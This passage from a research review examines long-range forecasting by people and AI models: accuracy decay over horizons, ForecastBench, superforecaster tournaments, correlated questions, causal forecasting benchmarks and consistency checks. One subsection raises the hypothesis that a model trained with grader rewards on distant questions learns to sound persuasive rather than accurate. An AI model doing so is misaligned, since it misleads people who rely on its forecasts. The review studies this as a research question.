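where α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. On borders, the curve reaches the uninformed score of 0.25 just after 50 years. The nuclear experts' curve is still below 0.25 after 100 years.

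These estimates are very uncertain because each curve is based on only three horizons. The curves also keep rising towards 1, the score for being certain and wrong every time. A forecaster with no information can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, so a sensible forecaster's curve should level off at 0.25 or lower.

In the PredictionBook data, the estimate of when forecasts become no better than chance depends heavily on how curves are fitted. When niplav fitted one type of curve to all the forecasts, the estimate was 18 years. Another type gave 75 days. Fitting curves to each question separately gave an average of about 10²¹ years, far longer than the age of the universe. These methods are too unreliable for deciding how far ahead to trust a forecast.

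### AI against the market, from weeks to hours

Most of the evidence about AI forecasts covers much shorter horizons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that takes 20 new events a day from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model forecasts an event several times before it resolves, and each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the closing time. If the first forecast is made 16 days before closing, the next are made 8, 4 and 2 days before. Every model gets the same search results and market prices, so differences in their scores come from how they use the information.

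The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Forecasts from all sources generally improved as resolution approached. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market price far from resolution, but worse scores close to it. Overall, GPT-5's score averaged 0.184 and the market's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

Comparing the models' scores with the market's at each horizon is more informative than tracking the models' scores alone, because market prices cover the same events and give a rough measure of how predictable those events were at each point.

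Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining broad knowledge when little news is available, while traders react faster when news breaks. The models could see the market price, so their early lead shows that they improved on it, which is easier than forecasting well without it. Early prices may also have been easy to beat if few people had traded yet. Most of the events (76%) were about sport.

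GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even its live forecasts "far from resolution" can't have been made more than about ten weeks ahead of these events. The test shows that a model's standing against the market can change as resolution approaches, but it provides no evidence about horizons of several years.

### AI in a simulated future

A simulation can quickly produce the outcomes needed to score long-range forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked 30 models 4,655 yes/no questions about a simulated world, at seven horizons from 30 to 210 turns ahead. In a selected group of models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.264 at the longest, peaking at 0.287 at the fifth. At the longest horizon, these models did worse on average than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, which means they were overconfident.

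The models also made numerical forecasts. Their average error on these was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30, measured by a score that extends the Brier score to ranges of values. Any forecaster's error would grow somewhat, because a quantity can drift further in 210 turns than in 30.

It isn't clear how well these results carry over to real events. The models' ranking in the simulation correlated at only 0.43 with their ranking on ForecastBench's real dataset questions, and a turn in the simulation has no fixed equivalent in months or years. Still, the results suggest that models don't become cautious enough as the horizon lengthens, which researchers can check against real forecasts.

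### What ForecastBench can show so far

ForecastBench is the best benchmark for that check. Each dataset question asks for forecasts at eight horizons: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days. The one-year forecasts from July 2024 came due in July 2025, and by December 2026 more than a year of later rounds had also come due. The first three-year forecasts will come due in July 2027, the first five-year ones in 2029 and the first ten-year ones in 2034. Karger and colleagues designed the benchmark to publish the forecasts and resolutions, so anyone can sort the scores by horizon.

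These questions can get easier as the horizon lengthens, so the results will need careful reading. Many are about whether a figure will be higher on a later date than it is now. Suppose a share index grows by an average of 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If the changes follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year, the index has a 52% chance of being higher in a week, 65% in a year and 88% in ten years. A forecaster who knows these probabilities expects a Brier score of 0.25 at one week, 0.23 at one year and 0.10 at ten years.

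A language model could score much better at ten years than at one week just by predicting that share prices will rise, as they usually do. To see whether it has any skill beyond that, researchers need to compare it at each horizon with a rule that continues the past trend.

Market questions cover other horizons because each resolves on a date its author chose. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that some of ForecastBench's market questions don't resolve until the end of 2050. Under the benchmark's original design, a good score on such a question before it resolves shows only that the prediction agreed with the latest crowd forecast.

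The effect of a model's age can also be mistaken for an effect of the horizon. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which language models' forecasts got worse over time, even when the models could retrieve news. If a model's training ended a year ago and it is asked about next month, its knowledge is old but the horizon is short. To measure the effect of the horizon alone, researchers should ask one model for all its forecasts on the same day.

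### Which forecasts to record now

ForecastBench already collects long-range forecasts on prices, interest rates and other time series, but wars, treaties, new laws and inventions need more attention. Researchers could start by asking current AI systems and human experts Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders, with deadlines in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2051. Results from the early deadlines would show within a few years how quickly accuracy falls, and results from the later ones could be compared with the forecasts from 1988 and 1997.

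Several choices would make the answers easier to interpret:

- Set all the deadlines in advance, and group the forecasts by deadline even if an event happens early.
- Let forecasters give probabilities well below 10%, since many important events are unlikely in any one decade.
- Record a base-rate forecast and a no-change forecast on the same day, using only information available then.
- Ask the same questions again every year, so that researchers can follow accuracy on one question as its deadline approaches.

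The choice of subjects matters as much. Tetlock and colleagues propose that skeptics of long-range forecasting and believers in it take turns choosing questions. If only believers choose, they may pick subjects that happen to favor their view, as nuclear weapons did.

Researchers should also start a new set of forecasts every year or two. Dillon points out that the pandemic probably affected many forecasts made in 2015, whatever their subject. One war or invention could make a thousand forecasts from the same week of 2026 all go wrong, so they would provide much less evidence than a thousand made over ten years.

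Some human forecasts can already be scored. Tetlock's old project also asked about refugee flows, mass starvation and epidemics up to 25 years ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, most of the project's forecasts were due to resolve by 2022 and the rest by 2026. Few people may have answered these questions, but even a small set of answers would show whether 25-year forecasts can beat a base rate on a third subject.

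## Whether good short-range forecasters can be trusted on long-range questions

Someone who needs a forecast for 2050 can't wait to see who was right, so they usually judge forecasters by their record on questions that have already resolved. That record helps only if skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Testing this directly would require the same forecasters to have long records at both ranges, and hardly any do. Most of the evidence is indirect, and it is mixed.

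### The case for carry-over

A forecaster who starts from how often similar events have happened, revises that estimate when evidence arrives and avoids overconfidence should do better on questions about both next month and 2045. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to forecast advanced AI, cites the IARPA tournament as proof that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters who substantially outperform baselines.

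Forecasting skill also seems to carry across subjects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. The early questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. If forecasting skill were specific to a subject, experts should have been clearly more accurate in their own fields, but superforecasters were about as accurate as they were. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

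Forecasters who do well on short-range questions may not do well on long-range ones. The nuclear experts in Tetlock's study were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, but the experts on borders had no lead to begin with. One reason for doubt is that long-range forecasters get little feedback. Someone who answers a hundred one-month questions a year sees a hundred outcomes and can correct their overconfidence, but nobody gets more than two or three rounds of feedback on 25-year forecasts in a career.

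### What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, above all about AI. Four months of discussion moved neither group much, although the organisers had hoped it would bring them together and participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Accuracy on the early questions looked like another way to settle the disagreement.

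By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, at horizons of up to about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* ranked participants by accuracy on these questions and compared the ranking with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So forecasters' accuracy didn't predict which side of the dispute they took. If the most accurate people had mostly been worried, or mostly calm, that would have been some reason to favor their view. But the result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows yet which forecasts for 2100 are right. Skill could carry over completely and still produce a correlation of zero if the less accurate people's forecasts for 2100 are too high as often as they are too low. The accurate forecasters would then agree with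 one another more closely, but their forecasts wouldn't tend to be higher or lower than everyone else's. The institute could check for this by comparing the spread of answers in each accuracy group, as well as the medians.

The early questions also did little to separate the participants, who were all fairly good. The median participant was 1.82 standard deviations ahead of a sample of educated members of the public, which would put an average member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. When the differences within a group are small, a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of them, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

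The problem is harder for rare disasters. Suppose one person thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another thinks it has a 0.1% chance. If the risk stays constant, the first should give it a 54% chance of happening between 2022 and 2100, and the second 7.5%. But on a question about a single year, if the first person is right, their expected Brier score is better by only 0.00008. It would take about 3,800 independent one-year questions of this kind to tell the two apart reliably.

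Another result suggests that participants may have done well on the early questions partly by expecting little to happen. Individual participants failed to beat either a no-change rule or a trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about slow-moving figures. The median of everyone's forecasts did better, by about one standard deviation, but it showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule and didn't beat the trend rule. Expecting little to happen is usually a safe bet over three years, but probably not over 78.

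The next wave of questions resolves in 2030. Researchers will then have scores for the same people at two horizons, up to about three years and about eight, which will be the tournament's first real test of whether short-range accuracy carries over to longer-range questions. Some of the questions could also help with the dispute over AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Most of what people learn in 2030 may come from a few surprising answers, like a yes to this question, if there are any.

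### AI progress, where good records failed

The tournament's clearest early surprises were about AI. Three of the questions concerned scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Each group had given the following probabilities to what happened.

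| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were too cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

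How much the four bad misses should count against the superforecasters depends on how independent the results were. If they were fully independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by roughly 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If that alone decided all four results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these two, and probably nearer the lower one.

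The best reply to people who say that AI progress has discredited the superforecasters is that a few misses on linked questions are weak evidence, especially when critics pick them because they are striking. According to Alexander, some experts deny that forecasting AI poses any special problem.

The reply is weaker when forecasters keep missing after they have had a chance to learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier contest, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Forecasters who update properly after a surprise should be about as likely to guess too high as too low the next time. Misses in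 the same direction from fresh forecasts are therefore stronger evidence of bias than four misses from the same summer.

The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, but he still expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

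Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and he attributes many of his misses to this hedging. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, the same misjudgment could explain many of their misses too.

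Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*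 (Romero, 2026) reports that the computer-checkable version runs to 17 million lines and has passed several independent checks.

An event with a true chance of 5% happens one time in twenty, so this miss proves little by itself. It matters more because the AI forecasters made the same mistake as the people. A system can match the superforecasters on ordinary questions and still make the same errors they do on other questions.

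AI progress can be forecast, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, helped to analyse a survey in which 421 people had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on a programming test (they forecast 88% and the result was 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% and 82%). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting $16 billion from three companies that reached $30.4 billion. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The organisers had recruited them through social media and a newsletter, not for their forecasting records. For forecasting AI, following the field closely seems to have been at least as useful as a record of good forecasts on other subjects.

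The survey also reproduced the tournament's main result on a smaller scale. People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected them later.

A good record on AI may transfer just as badly to other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions of what 2026 would look like. His technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots becoming agents and the size of the largest training runs, but his political and cultural ones, such as the internet splitting into separate ideological versions, mostly didn't. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario he helped write, China merges its AI efforts by mid-2026, but the main Chinese companies still compete. Nardo expects politics to matter more and more to how AI develops. If so, the people with the best records on AI will more often be forecasting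 outside the subject where they earned them.

### How many independent questions a record contains

The four linked misses are a small example of a problem that gets worse as forecasts reach further ahead. If one event can make most of two hundred forecasts wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent forecasts would.

A standard formula gives a rough equivalent. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, the average of the errors varies as much as it would with

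n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With 200 questions and r = 0.1, that is 200/20.9, or about 10.

| Questions | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| 200 | 67 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in the results, a thousand questions are worth no more than ten independent ones.

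The same formula applies when comparing two forecasters, with r as the correlation between the gaps in their scores on different questions. Suppose one forecaster is optimistic about AI, the other is sceptical, and both answer 200 questions about the 2030s. If correlation makes those questions equivalent to ten independent ones, and the gap on each question has a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier, the test can reliably detect only a difference in skill of at least about 0.14 Brier points. In October 2025, the gap between the best language model and the superforecasters was 0.02 points.

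The outcomes of different questions probably become more correlated as the horizon lengthens. Over the next month, Nepal's elections and Airbus's deliveries are almost unrelated. Over 25 years, a large war or a leap in AI could affect both. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended, and the boom that followed probably affected many of the tournament's AI questions at once. When the 2030 questions resolve, it would be a mistake to treat them as dozens of independent tests.

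Spreading questions across subjects helps much more than adding similar ones. If the 200 questions were split evenly among 20 subjects, with a correlation of 0.1 within each subject and none between subjects, they would be worth about 105 independent questions instead of 10. At long range, unrelated subjects are hard to find.

### When better short-range models do worse further ahead

Researchers can compare the same language model's forecasts at several horizons without waiting decades, by using simulations and old data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) did this in *Is Capability a Liability?* and found that the ranking of the models can reverse.

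Twenty-eight models forecast outcomes in simulated games of *Freeciv*, giving ranges instead of a single probability. A model might say that a civilisation's treasury has a 10% chance of being below one figure and a 90% chance of being below another. At 30 turns ahead, models with higher scores on general tests of ability gave better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.67. At 210 turns, the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), so the more capable models tended to do worse.

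The cause seems to be that better models are better at detecting growth. Suppose an epidemic has reached 100 cases a week and is doubling weekly. A strong model detects the doubling, so its forecast range for six weeks later extends to 6,400 cases, while a weak model's stops at 1,000. If the epidemic peaks early and falls back to 300, the top of the strong model's range is much further from the outcome. Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial epidemics, and the more capable models did worse. They also tested series that grew in a straight line before crashing, and there the more capable models did better. More capable models therefore do worse only when growth accelerates and the trend then breaks.

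Real data gave similar results. On 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation between ability and accuracy fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. The researchers used every season with good enough records, rather than picking seasons the models would get wrong. Three other datasets, on Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation, showed the same reversal, but the researchers had chosen those because the trend broke.

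In these tests, the models were mostly given numbers without labels. When the researchers told them which country's Covid-19 figures they were forecasting, the more capable models again did better than the less capable ones. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, but it still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

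The reversal did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively. Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the study, and later ones may be more careful. More capable models also remained better on yes/no questions scored by the Brier score. *ForecastBench-Sim* supports this last point by comparing how 30 models ranked on ForecastBench's real dataset questions with how they ranked in the game. The correlation was 0.63 at 30 turns, 0.17 at 150 and 0.48 at 210. With so few models the dip may be noise, but performance on real questions still partly predicted performance on the longest forecasts.

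The models wrongly predicted that fast growth would continue, whereas superforecasters wrongly predicted that fast growth in AI would slow down. Either habit can produce a good score over a few weeks, so a short-range record is little help in predicting which one a forecaster will apply to a question about 2040, or whether it will be the right one.

### Training on questions that resolve soon

The worry about training that Arun describes is a further reason for doubt, and it applies to AI but not to people. If a model is rewarded based on outcomes only for questions that resolve soon, and based on a grader's impression for distant ones, it may learn to be accurate on near questions and merely persuasive on distant ones. It can easily tell them apart because the deadline is in the question.

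In Arun's example, people ask an imaginary model called Requiem about an election three months away, and it gets wrong even intermediate events that it should have been able to predict. Requiem could forecast the election well, but its training hasn't led it to do so. This problem may be easier to fix than if the question were simply too hard for the model. Arun's post proposes recursive forecasting, which rewards the model for predicting its own later forecasts.

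No published experiment seems to have tested this hypothesis directly. It also assumes that developers train the model on distant questions with a grader. If they train only on questions that resolve soon, the model may apply the same habits to distant ones, whether or not they suit those questions.

The closest evidence comes from Merrill and colleagues, who compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the later stages of training, which include learning from human preferences. On artificial epidemics that crashed, the later training made the longest forecasts at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. It did this by making the models too confident in a trend, but nobody measured whether their answers had become more persuasive. Because the later stages combine several kinds of training, we also can't tell from this experiment which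 one did the harm.

Researchers could test the hypothesis now with open models and events that happened after those models' training data ended. They would train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding the first according to outcomes at every horizon up to six months, and the second according to outcomes up to one month and a grader's opinion after that. Both copies would then forecast new questions at all these horizons. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should be about as accurate as the first up to one month and clearly worse beyond it, even though the grader rates its longer-range answers more highly than the first copy's. If accuracy instead declined gradually in both copies, that would suggest that longer-range questions are just harder to forecast.

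### Conditional and causal questions

Long-range forecasts often depend on what people do in the meantime. Suppose an arms treaty has a 40% chance of collapsing, and the chance of war by 2060 is 30% if it collapses and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of war is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. A forecaster who says 15% whether or not the treaty collapses will get the same score on the question of whether war breaks out as one who gives the correct probability for each case. The first forecaster is no use to a government deciding how hard to defend the treaty, but a record on ordinary questions can't distinguish the two.

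AI systems did poorly on the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions, and Alexander describes the results as if the systems hadn't fully understood what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

A correct conditional forecast may not show what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a shop charges £3 for ice cream on hot days and sells 100, and charges £2 on cold days and sells 60. Someone who knows tomorrow's price can forecast sales very well. But if the shop raises its price to £3 on a cold day, it won't sell 100. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested this with programs that forecast sales and found that accurate forecasts didn't imply accurate estimates of what a price change would do. More data always improved the forecasts, but it improved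 the estimates only when prices hadn't been responding to demand. Choosing a program by its forecasts alone could mean choosing one of the worst at estimating the effect of a price change.

One way to get a causal forecast is to add the other influences, such as the weather in this case, as further conditions. Ten yes/no influences give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

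Researchers can check causal forecasts by replaying saved games of *Freeciv* with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* includes two small trials of this, one that switched a civilisation's government to a republic and one that gave it 500 gold. Telling nine models about the change moved their forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game, by between 0.01 and 0.06 on average. Adding a meaningless condition barely changed one model's Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without it), so the models probably weren't just reacting to the word "if".

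A larger test was less encouraging. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models forecast the effects of eleven kinds of change, such as altering a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to its neighbours. Most of the models did better than chance at forecasting whether a figure would rise or fall, but they were poor at forecasting by how much. On the paper's scale, a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 gold and a model forecasts 250, the error is one and a half times the true effect, so the forecast scores −0.5. In the main set of games, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3.

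A model could have scored zero by predicting no effect, so chance events in the game can't explain the negative scores, though they do limit how well anyone can do. The models mostly overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after a trivial edit as after a real one. They may have done poorly partly because they didn't know the game, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and 0.13 with a manual and extra tools.

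Models that were good at ordinary forecasting were not reliably good at predicting the direction of an effect. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities in the main games but among the weaker models at predicting direction. The benchmark's combined score correlated strongly with real forecasting leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95), but each comparison covered only four to six models, and the combined score hides differences between the two skills.

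The difference seems to matter to someone who acts on the advice. In a second experiment, one of the eleven models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played the game and received plans from Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and itself. Kimi K3 had the best ordinary forecasts of the four, yet its plans left the player 0.66 points worse off on average than plans the player had revised alone. Plans from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were better at judging hidden motives and the direction of effects, improved the result by 1.28 and 1.40 points. The experiment covered 36 simulated worlds and 20 turns of play, so the exact ranking may not replicate.

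## Scoring long-range forecasts before they resolve

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts which research topics in their field deserved priority. The experts ranked ways to check forecasts that haven't fully resolved near the top.

An interim score grades a forecast before its outcome is known. Researchers have proposed at least four kinds, which compare the forecast with the forecaster's other answers, another skilled group's forecasts, near-term events that should bear on it, or the forecaster's later forecasts. An interim score is useful only if the forecasters who do well on it also turn out to be accurate, and researchers have checked this almost entirely on questions that resolved within a few months.

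### Comparing a forecaster's answers with each other

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a certain country will have nuclear weapons by 2050. In a separate conversation, it gives a 55% chance that the country won't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Whatever the true chance is, at least one answer is wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more.

If the model had to trade at its own prices, someone could exploit the mistake. A trader could sell it one ticket for 60p that pays £1 if the country gets the weapons, and another for 55p that pays £1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect £1.15, pay out £1 whatever happens, and keep 15p. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, who proved that a trader can find a Dutch book exactly when a set of forecasts breaks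 the rules of probability.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. When they rotated or mirrored a position in ways that make no difference to the game, the program's estimate of the chance of winning could change by as much as 69%. Such large errors were rare, but a beginner could recognise them. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts, which strongly violated the negation rule on 11% of pairs and Bayes' rule on 59% of question sets.

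Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten rules and measured every violation by the profit a trader could guarantee. They assume a market with logarithmic prices, which makes mistakes near 0% and 100% more expensive. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

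Forecasts of 60% and 55% score 0.023. A pair of forecasts fails the check at a score of 0.01, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although their sum is also ten points from 100%.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

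| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rules about conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation rule correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on one of them. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, which probably explains part of the overall correlation. The models' error rates on MMLU, an academic test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten rules combined were only slightly more informative than an exam. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random noise expected from a sensible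 forecaster, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match in a narrower test. They divided the possible next-day returns on a share into four ranges and asked 15 models about the 14 events these ranges can form, such as a return in either of the top two, with a separate conversation for each event. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per £1 staked. (In the nuclear example it would be 7.5p, because the trader stakes £1 on each ticket.) The profit ranged from 0.2p against the most consistent model to about 20p against the least, and the models' ranking by profit had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score. However, some of the models' training data ran past the test dates, and a model that remembered the share prices would look both accurate and consistent.

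GPT-OSS-120B also answered questions about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7p to 0.8p at all three horizons, compared with 0.2p for the next day. The more complicated wording of the long-range questions may explain the increase. An examiner can measure consistency at ten years as easily as at one day, but nobody knows yet whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate that far ahead.

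Inconsistency among a single model's answers can also help identify which ones to distrust. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on invented problems with known correct probabilities. In one type of problem, the model uses a source's past record to judge whether the source's report is true. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that a careful source's report is true, and a 50% chance that a careless source's report is true. Those answers imply that the report has a 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% chance of being true. If the model says 65% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

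Within each model, larger gaps of this kind correlated with larger errors, at 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two answers that disagree can't both be right. The gap doesn't indicate which answer is more accurate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers clearly disagreed, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error.

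Simple checks are becoming less useful. Yang and colleagues found that by 2025 most models did very well on two of them, one of which tests the rule that Bitcoin can't be more likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000. Potash found that the newest models nearly always pass simple checks such as whether probabilities add up to 100%. Even on the harder problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and implied answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Evaluators who want to rank the best systems will need checks that those systems still fail.

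### Consistent and wrong

If forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but forecasts that pass a consistency check may still all be wrong. A model that gives the country a 60% chance of getting nuclear weapons and a 40% chance of not getting them passes the check even if the true chance of getting them is 5%. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. No trader could guarantee a profit by betting against this forecaster, who would still lose almost every bet.

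Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies several of their rules. Checking each rule shows that it satisfies seven of the ten. It fails the conditional rules in the table, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. An examiner should therefore give the conditional rules more weight than the negation or rewording rules. The conditional rules also tracked accuracy best.

Consistency becomes a weaker sign of accuracy once developers aim for it directly. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to remove the trader's profit. The model became more consistent on the rules they used, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A correction can easily make a good answer worse. If 60% was right in the nuclear example and 55% was the mistake, splitting the difference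 changes the good forecast to 52.5%.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with search tools on ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, they generated related ones and had the same system answer them. When an off-the-shelf language model reconciled the answers, every measured inconsistency disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A model they trained for the task reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

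The trained model learned from the outcomes of earlier questions as well as from consistency rules. It also read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. The experiment is good evidence that developers don't have to choose between consistency and accuracy, but it doesn't show that they could train a good forecaster on consistency alone.

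Consistency also depends on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost vanished, presumably because it could make the numbers add up. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the model's forecasts significantly less consistent. A fair comparison therefore needs the same wording for every model and a separate conversation for every question.

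### Predicting what another skilled group will say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is usually to work out the right answer.

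Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether this incentive works as well as paying for accuracy. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 423 people competed for $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts.
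- 428 people competed for the same prizes, but had to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
- 433 people entered a random prize draw, so accuracy earned them nothing.

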